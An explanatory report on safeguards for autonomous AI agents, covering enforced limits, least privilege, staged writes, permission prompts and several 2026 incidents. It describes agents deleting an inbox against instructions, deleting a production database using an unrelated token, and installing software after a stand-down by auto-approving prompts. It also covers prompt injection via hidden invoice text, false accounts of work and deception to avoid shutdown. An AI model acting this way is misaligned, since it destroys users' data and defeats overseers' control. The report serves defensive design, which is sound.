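# Built-in safeguards, self-monitoring and human final decisions in autonomous AI agents

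## How an AI agent acts, and where safeguards and people can be placed

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it has finished a task. A person decides what to do with the text a chatbot produces, but an agent itself runs commands on a computer, edits files, sends email, makes bookings or moves money, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them. Businesses already use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork.

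Designers try to limit the harm by building in safeguards that the agent cannot switch off, having the agent monitor its own work, letting it adapt to feedback, and leaving the final decision to a person. Each measure acts at a particular point in the loop, and much of what it can prevent depends on that point.

### The loop

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to pay its overdue invoices. The model at the centre can do nothing but produce text. Everything else falls to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that carries out its requests and can refuse them. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, gives the harness four jobs: it stands between the model's output and any outside action, keeps track of the work from one call of the model to the next, restricts which actions the model may choose, and stores memory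 and records outside the model. One round of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the firm's request, any standing instructions, a description of the available tools (search the mailbox, read the accounts, make a payment) and the history so far.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for one concrete action. The first might be a request to list all unpaid invoices due before today.
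3. The harness compares the call with its permission settings and, if they allow it, runs it.
4. The harness adds the result, say eleven invoices, to the history and sends the whole thing back to the model.

Next, the model asks to open the first invoice, then to look up the supplier's bank details, then to pay. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call, somebody interrupts, or the harness reaches its cap on rounds. Liu compared the main agent systems of early 2026 and found such a cap in every harness.

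*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors accumulate over the rounds and that some actions have effects nobody can reverse. If the agent takes an outdated account number from an old email in round three, the payment, the ledger entry and the note to the supplier all rely on that number, and each looks fine on its own. But because steps 2 and 3 are separate, there is always a gap between the model writing "pay" and the bank receiving an order, and almost every effective safeguard makes use of that gap.

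### Four measures on one payment

Suppose the agent now proposes to pay $7,200 to a supplier. If the firm has limited the payment tool to $5,000 and a list of known suppliers, the harness rejects the call and returns the rejection to the model as the result. A sandbox is a blunter safeguard, a restricted environment in which an agent can act but cannot reach files, networks or accounts outside it. An agent in a sandbox could prepare payments but would have no connection to the bank.

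Self-monitoring comes earlier, before the model requests the payment. The agent compares its plan with the request and with what it has found, checking, for example, whether the invoice is really overdue and whether it appears twice in the list. It may drop the payment, or stop and ask. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a similar example with travel expenses. The expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent recognizes that it does not know the cap and asks whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

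Feedback works more slowly. When the bookkeeper refuses a payment and remarks that this supplier is always paid at the end of the month, the system stores the remark and applies it to later invoices. Someone or something else still has to catch the first mistake.

Finally, the harness can pause before making a payment and show the bookkeeper a permission prompt, which gives the amount, payee and invoice and asks them to approve or refuse that one call. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, names payments, permanent deletion and outgoing messages as cases for human approval.

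The ceiling and the pause apply regardless of what the model concludes. But when the agent checks its own plan or uses an earlier correction, it relies on the model whose judgement is in doubt.

### Instructions, enforced limits and least privilege

The firm could also have told the agent in its instructions never to pay more than $5,000 without asking. This is the same rule as the ceiling, but it is much weaker in practice because the model processes the instruction as one piece of text among many. The model will usually comply, but it may lose track of the instruction in a long history or give more weight to an email that contradicts it.

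According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the software enforces permission rules, while instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the software allows. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls the enforced kind of limit "tool fencing". A designer can restrict the targets a tool may reach (only these suppliers) or the values it accepts (only amounts up to $5,000), and the tool rejects any call outside those limits before anything happens. IMDA also prefers enforced limits to prompts, and recommends more monitoring or human review wherever an organisation has to rely on weaker controls.

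The word "guardrail" can mean either an instruction to the model or a limit that software enforces. Anthropic's account of the travel-expenses agent includes both guardrails and instructions in the "harness", and its example of what a harness might contain is an instruction to flag anything over $100. A buyer who hears that an agent has guardrails should ask which kind they are.

Enforced limits also have a weakness, because they restrict only what they specify. A limit of $5,000 per payment does not stop two payments of $3,600, so a firm that wants to cap daily spending has to set a daily limit.

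Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce the design of permissions to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The standard answer to the first is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The invoice agent has to read invoices, look up suppliers and request payments. It does not need to change a supplier's bank details or delete mail, so it should have no tool for either.

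The reason is both that the agent may err and that an attacker may exploit its access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes an invented case close to this one. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent. Narrower access would not have prevented the break-in, but would have made it much less profitable. The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data. By that standard, a firm should not let an agent pay invoices unattended.

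### Actions that nobody can take back

The bookkeeper can delete a draft payment in a second, but to recover a completed one, the firm has to ask the recipient to send the money back. Safin and Balta insist that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it, so a person's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

A designer can change the action so that the agent writes to a draft or pending record and a separate step makes the record final. Safin and Balta call this method "write staging". An agent that places eleven payments in the bank's approval queue has done nearly all of the work, but nothing it has done is irreversible. The receiving system must support drafts, or the designer must add a layer that imitates them and causes some delay.

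Whether an action is reversible is not always obvious beforehand. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that used a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved, and the booking system gave it no way to reverse the removal. The stakes were small, but whether an action can be reversed depends on the system in which it is taken, not on how important it looks.

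### Approving, watching, and the levels between

A person can oversee an agent as an approver or as an observer. An approver must consent before the agent acts, while an observer watches the agent, which proceeds unless the observer interrupts. Government documents often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". Australia's Digital Transformation Agency accepts both for public bodies but wants humans to have a way to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. A bank transfer takes moments, so an observer who notices a wrong account number a minute later is too late to prevent the loss.

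Safin and Balta, who work at a Bavarian research institute, use two scales to describe this distinction. The autonomy scale, which they adapted from Feng and colleagues, measures how much the agent does without a person. The agency scale measures what the agent can reach and change.

| Level | Autonomy: the person's role | Agency: the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: orders each sub-task | Works only on the text supplied, without tools |
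| 2 | Collaborator: works back and forth with the agent | Safe local tools, no outside systems |
| 3 | Consultant: confirms the direction while the agent leads the planning | Reads outside sources but cannot change them |
| 4 | Approver: signs off consequential actions | Changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Observer: monitors and can intervene | Changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final filings |

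The levels of agency and autonomy in the two columns can vary independently. An agent that makes payments sits at agency level 5 whether the bookkeeper approves each one (autonomy 4) or only watches (autonomy 5). The paper's main claim is that a designer should still not set the two levels independently. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances a person has to correct it, so its agency has to be limited to what the model can handle reliably alone. Safin and Balta favor two combinations: a powerful tool that a person triggers step by step, and a monitor that runs by itself but can only read. High agency combined with high autonomy, which they illustrate with an agent that carries out a whole procurement process, is the most valuable combination and the hardest to justify. Their reasoning is qualitative, and they ask for empirical tests of it.

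They also describe two ways of involving a person. A checkpoint is a pause that comes at the same step every time, however confident the agent is. Escalation is a pause that the agent starts because its confidence is low, its information is contradictory or the case lies outside its remit. For the invoices, a checkpoint would send all eleven payments to the bookkeeper, while escalation might send only the one where the account number on the invoice differs from the number on file.

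Escalation takes less of people's time than checkpoints, but an agent that has confidently misread an account number will not escalate. Checkpoints guard against such errors only as long as the approver still reads the requests, and people who approve many requests become inattentive or start to trust the agent's suggestions too readily.

In one of the paper's worked examples, a public body wanted an agent to sort incoming documents and email each to the right department. The cautious option was a checkpoint before each email, where an expert would confirm the choice of department. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers left this checkpoint out of the production system and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. That seems reasonable, since a person received every email and could notice a misdirected document. Safin and Balta add that they would have staged the writes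 if the agent had been changing an official record directly. Recipients are not a reliable check on the invoice agent, because someone who notices a mistaken payment may keep quiet.

### Separate parts and adjustable limits

The idea that checking should be a separate component predates most of the products. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, first posted in 2023) reviews 57 studies and derives a reference architecture, a general template for building agents. It has a memory, a planner and an execution engine that carries out the plan and monitors its progress. The planner can take criticism of a plan from the agent itself, another agent or model, or a human. A set of plug-ins adds a risk assessor that runs continuously, a "black box recorder" that keeps the inputs and outputs of every component, and guardrails between the model and everything it communicates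 with. The guardrails include lists of permitted and prohibited actions.

To evaluate the template, Lu and colleagues mapped two existing systems, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT, onto it. This supports the claim that the vocabulary fits real agents, but it is no evidence that the guardrails stop anything. Safin and Balta's later paper differs mostly in emphasis. Lu and colleagues list the parts an agent should have, while Safin and Balta consider how much freedom an agent with such parts should get.

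Modularity means that the part that checks is separate from the part that acts. The firm can test its payment checker on a thousand invented payments without running the agent, and it can replace the agent's model while keeping the payment ceiling. The checker can be a simple rule, a person, or an automated reviewer, which is a second model that approves or blocks tool calls in a person's place. Separation also protects the evidence of what the agent did, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to have no write access to their own logs.

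Testing the parts separately has limits. Liu argues that the model and harness should be evaluated together, and cites WildClawBench, a benchmark that keeps the tasks fixed and varies the harness. Results on the same task can differ from one harness to another. The firm can therefore replace the model without rebuilding the checker, but it should test the new combination before giving it access to the bank.

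Configurability concerns who may set an agent's limits, usually its maker, the organisation that deploys it and the user. The maker chooses the defaults and the limits nobody can change. The organisation sets rules for its staff; in Claude Code, for instance, administrators can use managed settings that individual users cannot override. The user chooses among the options that remain. In Anthropic's consumer products, a user can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", and so let the agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. IMDA suggests that users might set their own threshold for purchases and that, as a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under that rule, the firm's bookkeeper could lower the $5,000 ceiling to $1,000 but not raise it to $50,000.

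How well adjustable limits work depends on their settings, and many users never change the defaults. IMDA warns that OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, is permissive by default. It tells organisations to tighten the assistant's configuration before they use it.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons.

The first is overreach, where the agent understands the goal and has no other, but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from the company's internal log, an agent met a login error halfway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. The invoice agent would be overreaching if it found the current account short of funds and topped it up from the owner's savings.

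An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it might believe that it is working in the accounting software's test mode when the payments are real.

In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, they might add a line in white type to a PDF invoice, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update the account number before paying.

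The last possibility is that the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every new model for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more concerned. They note that some AI systems have shown they are capable of strategic deception, for example by misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down.

These causes matter for the choice of safeguard. Blocking the action itself works against all four, because the bank does not receive the order, whatever the motive. Self-monitoring should work best against honest mistakes, where a second look may turn up the missing fact. It is a poor defence against overreach, because the agent reviews the plan with the same judgement it used to approve it. It is even weaker against an injection, because the hidden instruction is part of the material the agent uses for its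 check. An agent with a goal of its own would have no reason to report itself.

### Two kinds of error

A checker that decides which actions may proceed can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. A checker can have a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false-block rate of zero by allowing everything, but it would be useless in either case.

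A checker's error rates are misleading unless one also knows how rare dangerous actions are. If 20 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a checker with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1% catches 18 of them and lets 2 through. It also blocks 1% of the 9,980 acceptable actions, or about 100. Only 18 of the roughly 118 blocked actions, about 15%, are therefore dangerous. If a person reviews every block, the right decision is to approve about 85% of the time, and people doing this kind of work tend to stop reading what they approve.

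A stricter checker misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more safe ones. If a new setting halves the miss rate to 5% and raises the false-block rate to 5%, one dangerous action gets through instead of two, but false blocks rise from about 100 to 499. That may be worthwhile for payments of $5,000, but it almost certainly isn't for edits to a draft.

The miss rate in this example is also less certain than the false-block rate. The false-block rate is based on nearly ten thousand cases and the miss rate on only twenty, so one more miss would raise the miss rate from 10% to 15%.

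## Two deletions in 2026: an inbox and a company database

In February 2026 an agent deleted hundreds of emails after its user had told it to wait for her approval. In April another agent deleted a company's live database, although its instructions warned it against destructive commands. Neither case involved an attacker. Both agents had enough access to carry out the deletions despite their instructions.

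### The inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw, the open-source assistant with permissive defaults, on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. For weeks she had let it sort a small "toy" inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her admitting that its success with that inbox made her overconfident.

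Then she gave it her real inbox. Her message asked the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied her account onto his weblog on 23 February and described her screenshot. The screenshot shows the agent running shell commands against the mailbox, with its own comments such as "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, killed the processes.

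Commenters pointed out to Yue that OpenClaw already had a hard-coded stop word, and that a message consisting only of "stop" would have halted the agent. Her stop messages contained other words, so they probably reached the model as ordinary text. Version 2026.2.24, which by its number dates from the day after Willison's post, extends the list of phrases that halt a run, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The list now includes "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact words "do not do that". The notes do not mention Yue, but two of her three messages would now work. "Stop don't do anything" probably would not, because the software still compares the whole message with its list, which leaves users to guess the right phrase in an emergency.

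### How compaction can lose an instruction

Yue says the deletions happened because her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent's history grows with every email it opens. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction*, when a conversation nears this limit, the software automatically replaces the older part with a summary and keeps the recent messages as they are. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer sees it. Before summarizing, OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important notes to memory files.

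*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) presents a benchmark for whether side instructions survive compaction. In its formula, compaction starts when ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens (the word fragments that models process), L is the model's limit and α is a fraction that the designer chooses. Suppose that L is 200,000 tokens, α is 0.8 and an average email takes 300 tokens. Fifty test emails come to 15,000 tokens, far below the threshold of 160,000, which a real inbox reaches after about 530 emails. However long a test on a small inbox runs without trouble, it may therefore never trigger compaction, the step that fails. The user gave her instruction at the start, so it is among the first text to be summarised.

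Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested for this kind of loss by running seven models through 1,323 episodes with a rule in the agent's context. The models never broke the rule while it was visible, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of episodes, and in up to 59% in the worst case. Violations stayed at zero when the summary kept the rule and reached 38% when it dropped the rule, so the missing text seems to have caused them. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for general safety norms. This is to be expected, since models learn in training not to help with crimes, but an instruction like "wait until I tell you" exists only in the conversation. Copying the rule word for word past each compaction took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero, though Chen reports cases where it still fails.

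*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar bias in real coding sessions. Compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what not to touch six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Yet on benchmark tasks, models with very large context windows scored almost the same even when the researchers forced early compaction. An agent can reread its code from disk, but not a rule that its user typed once. A developer who judges compaction by benchmark scores would hardly notice that such rules were being lost.

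This makes Yue's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Her screenshot shows the deletions but not the summary that replaced her instruction, and models sometimes fail to follow instructions that are still in their context. Afterwards the agent apologised and said it would save her request as a permanent rule. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction, which should help keep the rule from being lost, but the model can still fail to follow it.

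### The database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. A day after the accident, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that authorizes one program to send commands to another. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage.

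One call then took nine seconds to delete the live production database that customers relied on, along with the backups Railway kept in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, firms had no record of the people who came to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

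The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane places it on a Friday, the day after 23 April, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday, and the same report says elsewhere that the deletion came one day after 23 April.

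When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It also quoted one of its standing rules, which forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent went against the rule's purpose without breaking its literal wording.

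Crane presents this text as a confession. It is useful for the wording of the rule, which Crane confirms is consistent with Cursor's published instructions, but it reveals little about why the agent acted. Live Science points out that a model produces such statements from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic, so an angry customer who asks for an explanation is likely to get an apology.

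Railway's version comes from its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms the essentials. The agent found a valid token on the user's machine, and Railway's API carried out the order at once. There are two points of disagreement:

- Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", with unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and that customers can restrict the latter to one environment. But the post concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path led to a token with more access than the work needed.
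- Crane believed that the recent backups were gone. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them look unavailable in the interface, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site in any case.

The outcome supports Railway's position on the backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all of it back. But for three days, Crane did not know whether the data could be recovered.

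Railway also changed its software. Previously, a customer who deleted a volume from the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a public support thread about another customer's loss on 13 April, a Railway employee explains that the recovery window applies only to the website. Since the PocketOS accident, customers have also had 48 hours to undo deletions made through the API, and Railway delays the deletion of backups as well. It has also promised to make clearer what each token allows.

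### Which change would have stopped which deletion

| Design change | Yue's inbox | PocketOS's database |
|---|---|---|
| Harness holds deletions for approval | Stops them, if it covers shell commands | Stops it only if the harness or the approver recognises the call as a deletion of live data |
| Narrower access | Stops them: the agent needs only to read mail in order to make suggestions | Stops it: a token for staging cannot delete a production volume |
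| Delayed deletion | Does not stop them, but makes them easy to undo | Does not stop the call, but prevents the permanent loss |
| Separate backups | Do not stop them; restore mail up to the last copy | Do not stop it; restore data up to the last copy |
| A firmer instruction | Unreliable | Unreliable: the agent already had a rule against destructive commands |

For the inbox, approval enforced by the harness is the obvious choice. The rule would then be a software setting rather than a line in the conversation, so compaction could not remove it. The harness would also have to check shell commands, because this agent used them to reach the mail. Read-only access would have worked just as well while the agent only made suggestions, but Yue would have had to widen it to let the agent carry them out.

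The same approval step would have been much less reliable at PocketOS. The command was a web request containing the word "volumeDelete" and a long identifier. A careful reader would have seen that it deleted something, but could not have told from the identifier that the volume held live customer data. The agent itself had misjudged what the volume held, and people often approve commands they do not understand.

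A narrower token would have prevented the deletion if somebody had chosen to use one. Railway's project tokens limit where a program can act, but Crane wanted to limit what it can do, for example by allowing it only to change domains. Delayed deletion seems the better safeguard because it does not depend on every customer making the right choice in advance. It also protects against mistakes by tired employees as well as by agents. However, somebody has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. That was no problem for PocketOS, but a firm that opens a database once a month could miss the deadline.

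Crane also argues that Railway should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one by text message. An accident in a university laboratory shows why that condition matters.

### An approval that nobody gave

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes six agents that supported a research laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The main agent, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run any shell command. Another agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. The main agent was instructed to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking. Its instructions did not cover installing software.

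One day the head of the laboratory asked both agents about a new developer tool. The main agent recommended "immediate installation". The reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined the security risks or shown a need for the tool, and the head agreed not to install it. The reviewing agent then told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked whether there were any insights from the day. The main agent answered that the laboratory's systems had a configuration problem and that this tool would solve it. The head of the laboratory replied "continué", which they habitually used to mean "keep talking". The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began installing in the same turn, so nobody had a chance to correct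 it before the installation began.

The installer paused for confirmation. The agent reran it with an option that answers yes to every question, which installed 107 components and overwrote the registry listing the agent's 17 existing skills. It then installed a package for the whole machine, tried and failed to set up a login, and finally attempted a command with administrator rights, which the operating system blocked. Twelve minutes after the exchange began, the head of the laboratory noticed and wrote "Stop", and this agent did stop.

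Like Yue's instruction, the stand-down failed because it was only a message. It had not been deleted, but the agent could give other text more weight. The installer's question was no better as a safeguard, since the agent could answer it itself. The operating system's refusal was the safeguard that worked. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that a refusal should become an enforced rule, and that consequential actions should require approval in a fixed form, renewed whenever the agent moves to a higher level of access. Under that requirement, "continué" could not have counted as consent.

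About 18 hours later, the independent reviewing agent found and removed the machine-wide package, but it missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which a forensic review found days later.

The case is also relevant to the PocketOS confession. Unprompted, the main agent described what it had done as a technical failure caused by a missing dependency, but in a later structured interview it described a policy violation. The same model produced both accounts, and the difference seems to come from how people asked.

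This is a single accident in an unusually permissive system, and Cuadros, who built and ran the system, also took part in the events. The authors suspect that the enthusiastic thread helped lead the agent to act, but they say that one case cannot establish this. The sequence of commands is better supported because it comes from system logs.

### 290 reports of damaged files

Single accidents reveal little about which failures are common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, ending just before the PocketOS accident. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers report faults in software, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of vulnerabilities. They concern 13 products, most often Claude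 Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61). Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw that had not yet hurt anyone. The researchers classified 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290 and then reviewed its labels.

They assigned the causes to the model, the harness and the user. Many reports have more than one cause, so the numbers add up to more than 290.

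| Where the cause lay | Reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instruction not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails that did not work (147), fixed policies that did not suit the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval of everything (80), approval of a request that did not show its effects (31) |

Among the reports of agents failing to follow instructions, 28 involve an instruction lost in compaction, the cause Yue suspected, and 38 involve a model ignoring an instruction. Losing instructions in compaction is therefore a recurrent problem, but fixing it would not stop models from ignoring instructions, which is more frequent.

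The most common guardrail failure (77 reports) was a restriction that covered only the harness's own tools. A harness may stop the agent from opening a certain file with the built-in reading tool, but the agent can still read it with a shell command. Filters on shell commands failed in 52 reports because they examine the text of a command and not its effect. Blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, leaves many other ways to delete them. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and accidentally deleted the user's home directory, because the shell uses that character as an abbreviation for it.

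In the 207 reports with actual harm or a demonstrated attack, agents overwrote files (44%), deleted them (39%) or leaked secrets (17%). Where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. In 40% of the cases where the outcome is known, the data loss or leak was irreversible.

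These figures do not measure the risk of using an agent, because people report disasters but not uneventful sessions. Claude Code may lead the list only because many people use it. The study is better evidence of how agents cause harm than of how often they do. Its figure for agents that did not notice the damage matters most for safeguards, because an agent cannot correct or report an error it has not noticed.

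### Changes that wait for a person

Zhong and colleagues propose that the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files, should do the checking. It knows which files a command really changes, however the command is worded. Their program, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the disk and works as follows:

1. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS changes a copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only hides it from the agent. The originals stay where they are.
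2. After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned attempt.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and makes them permanent or discards them. The agent can do neither.

YoloFS applies the write staging that Safin and Balta recommend to every file on the machine. Staging cannot protect secrets, because reading a password can't be undone. When a command tries to open a file that contains secrets, YoloFS pauses, names the file and asks the user for permission. The user's answer can become a rule for that file that applies to any later command.

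To test the idea, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code without YoloFS and GitHub's Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in one. Google's Gemini let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked in all 11 whether it could run the command outside its sandbox, but its question showed the command and not the damage, so the researchers did not count this as a success.

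With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks without being told to look for any. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a new folder, then deleted the original, which Claude took for a normal part of deployment. YoloFS still held those changes back for the user to review.

The researchers conclude that YoloFS prevented harm to the real files in all 11 tasks, but this holds only until the user makes the changes permanent. The experiment did not test whether users would spot the three bad changes that the agent had found reasonable. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a list of two deleted files is much easier to read than the changes from a day's work.

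YoloFS doesn't seem to hinder routine work much. On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Codex succeeded 100% of the time and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, with or without YoloFS. Reading and writing were at most about 2% slower than on an ordinary filesystem.

YoloFS would not have saved Yue's mail or Crane's database, because both were on other companies' servers. It might have interrupted the database deletion a step earlier, when the agent opened the file containing the token. But by default it lets an agent read everything in its project folder, so it could have done this only if the file was outside that folder.

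Undoing an action on somebody else's server takes preparation. *CoAgent* (2026) presents a system for several agents working on the same data, in which each tool has three parts. The first saves whatever a reversal would need, the second performs the action, and the third can restore the earlier state. For example, a tool that deletes a database first stores a copy of the database's structure and contents, because that information is gone after the deletion. Payments and mail sent to outsiders cannot be reversed, so the system makes these actions wait until every agent ahead in the order has finished.

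An agent or its user also needs to know which actions belong in that group. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools that agents can use on a five-level scale of reversibility. Their ratings disagreed with the tools' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools where they could compare the two. Some of these disagreements may be errors in the ratings, which are drafts. A reviewer who used AI assistance reached a verdict on 148 ratings and agreed with only 75. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on what the software had saved beforehand and on what had changed since.

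The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found a way to roll anything back in only 27. Most of the difficulty is in reversing effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, and mechanisms for that are even rarer. Railway's 48-hour window is one such mechanism, and it works for any agent because the service that holds the data provides it.

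## Asking a person before each action: permission prompts in coding agents

Railway's 48-hour window helps after an agent has deleted something. A permission prompt can prevent the deletion, but only if the person reads and understands it. Most of the evidence on whether people do so comes from Claude Code, because Anthropic has published figures on how its users answer prompts and has run a large experiment.

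### What the developer sees

Until August 2026, Claude Code started new sessions in what Anthropic now calls manual mode. In this mode, according to Anthropic, the program stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. If the agent wants to run a project's tests, the developer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and four possible answers:

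- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that start with `npm test`
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which an automated reviewer decides in the developer's place
- no

The developer can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. If the developer refuses with a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and continues, but without a comment the agent stops until the developer tells it what to do next. Approving is therefore the quickest way to keep the work going, and two of the three ways to approve also reduce the number of later prompts.

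Commands that only read, such as `ls` (which lists files) and `cat` (which displays them), run without a prompt. An agent in the same position as the one at PocketOS could therefore find a token in a project file without asking anyone, and the first prompt would appear only when it tried to run the deletion.

Other products ask for permission at different points. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini and Copilot asked before their built-in tools changed a file in the project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. For files outside the project, Gemini and Copilot refused access, and Cursor allowed it without asking.

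### One click, many commands

According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, "don't ask again" covers file edits only until the session ends. For a shell command, the harness saves the answer as a permission rule and applies it in every later session in that project.

An asterisk in a rule stands for any text, so `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history, while `git *` lets it run every git command, including those that discard work. `python *` allows even more, because the agent can write a Python program that does almost anything and then run it. Developers can also write rules that refuse a command or always require a prompt, and these override any rule that allows the command, even a more specific one.

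A developer may create a broad permission rule without much thought. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The permission prompt showed a long shell script and included an option to skip future prompts for `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who chose this option to save time would also have approved later uses of the command on other files.

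*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes "always allow" as a trade-off, because it spares people prompts but silently widens what they trust the agent to do. It also finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which reveals little about what the command will do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run.

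### How people answer

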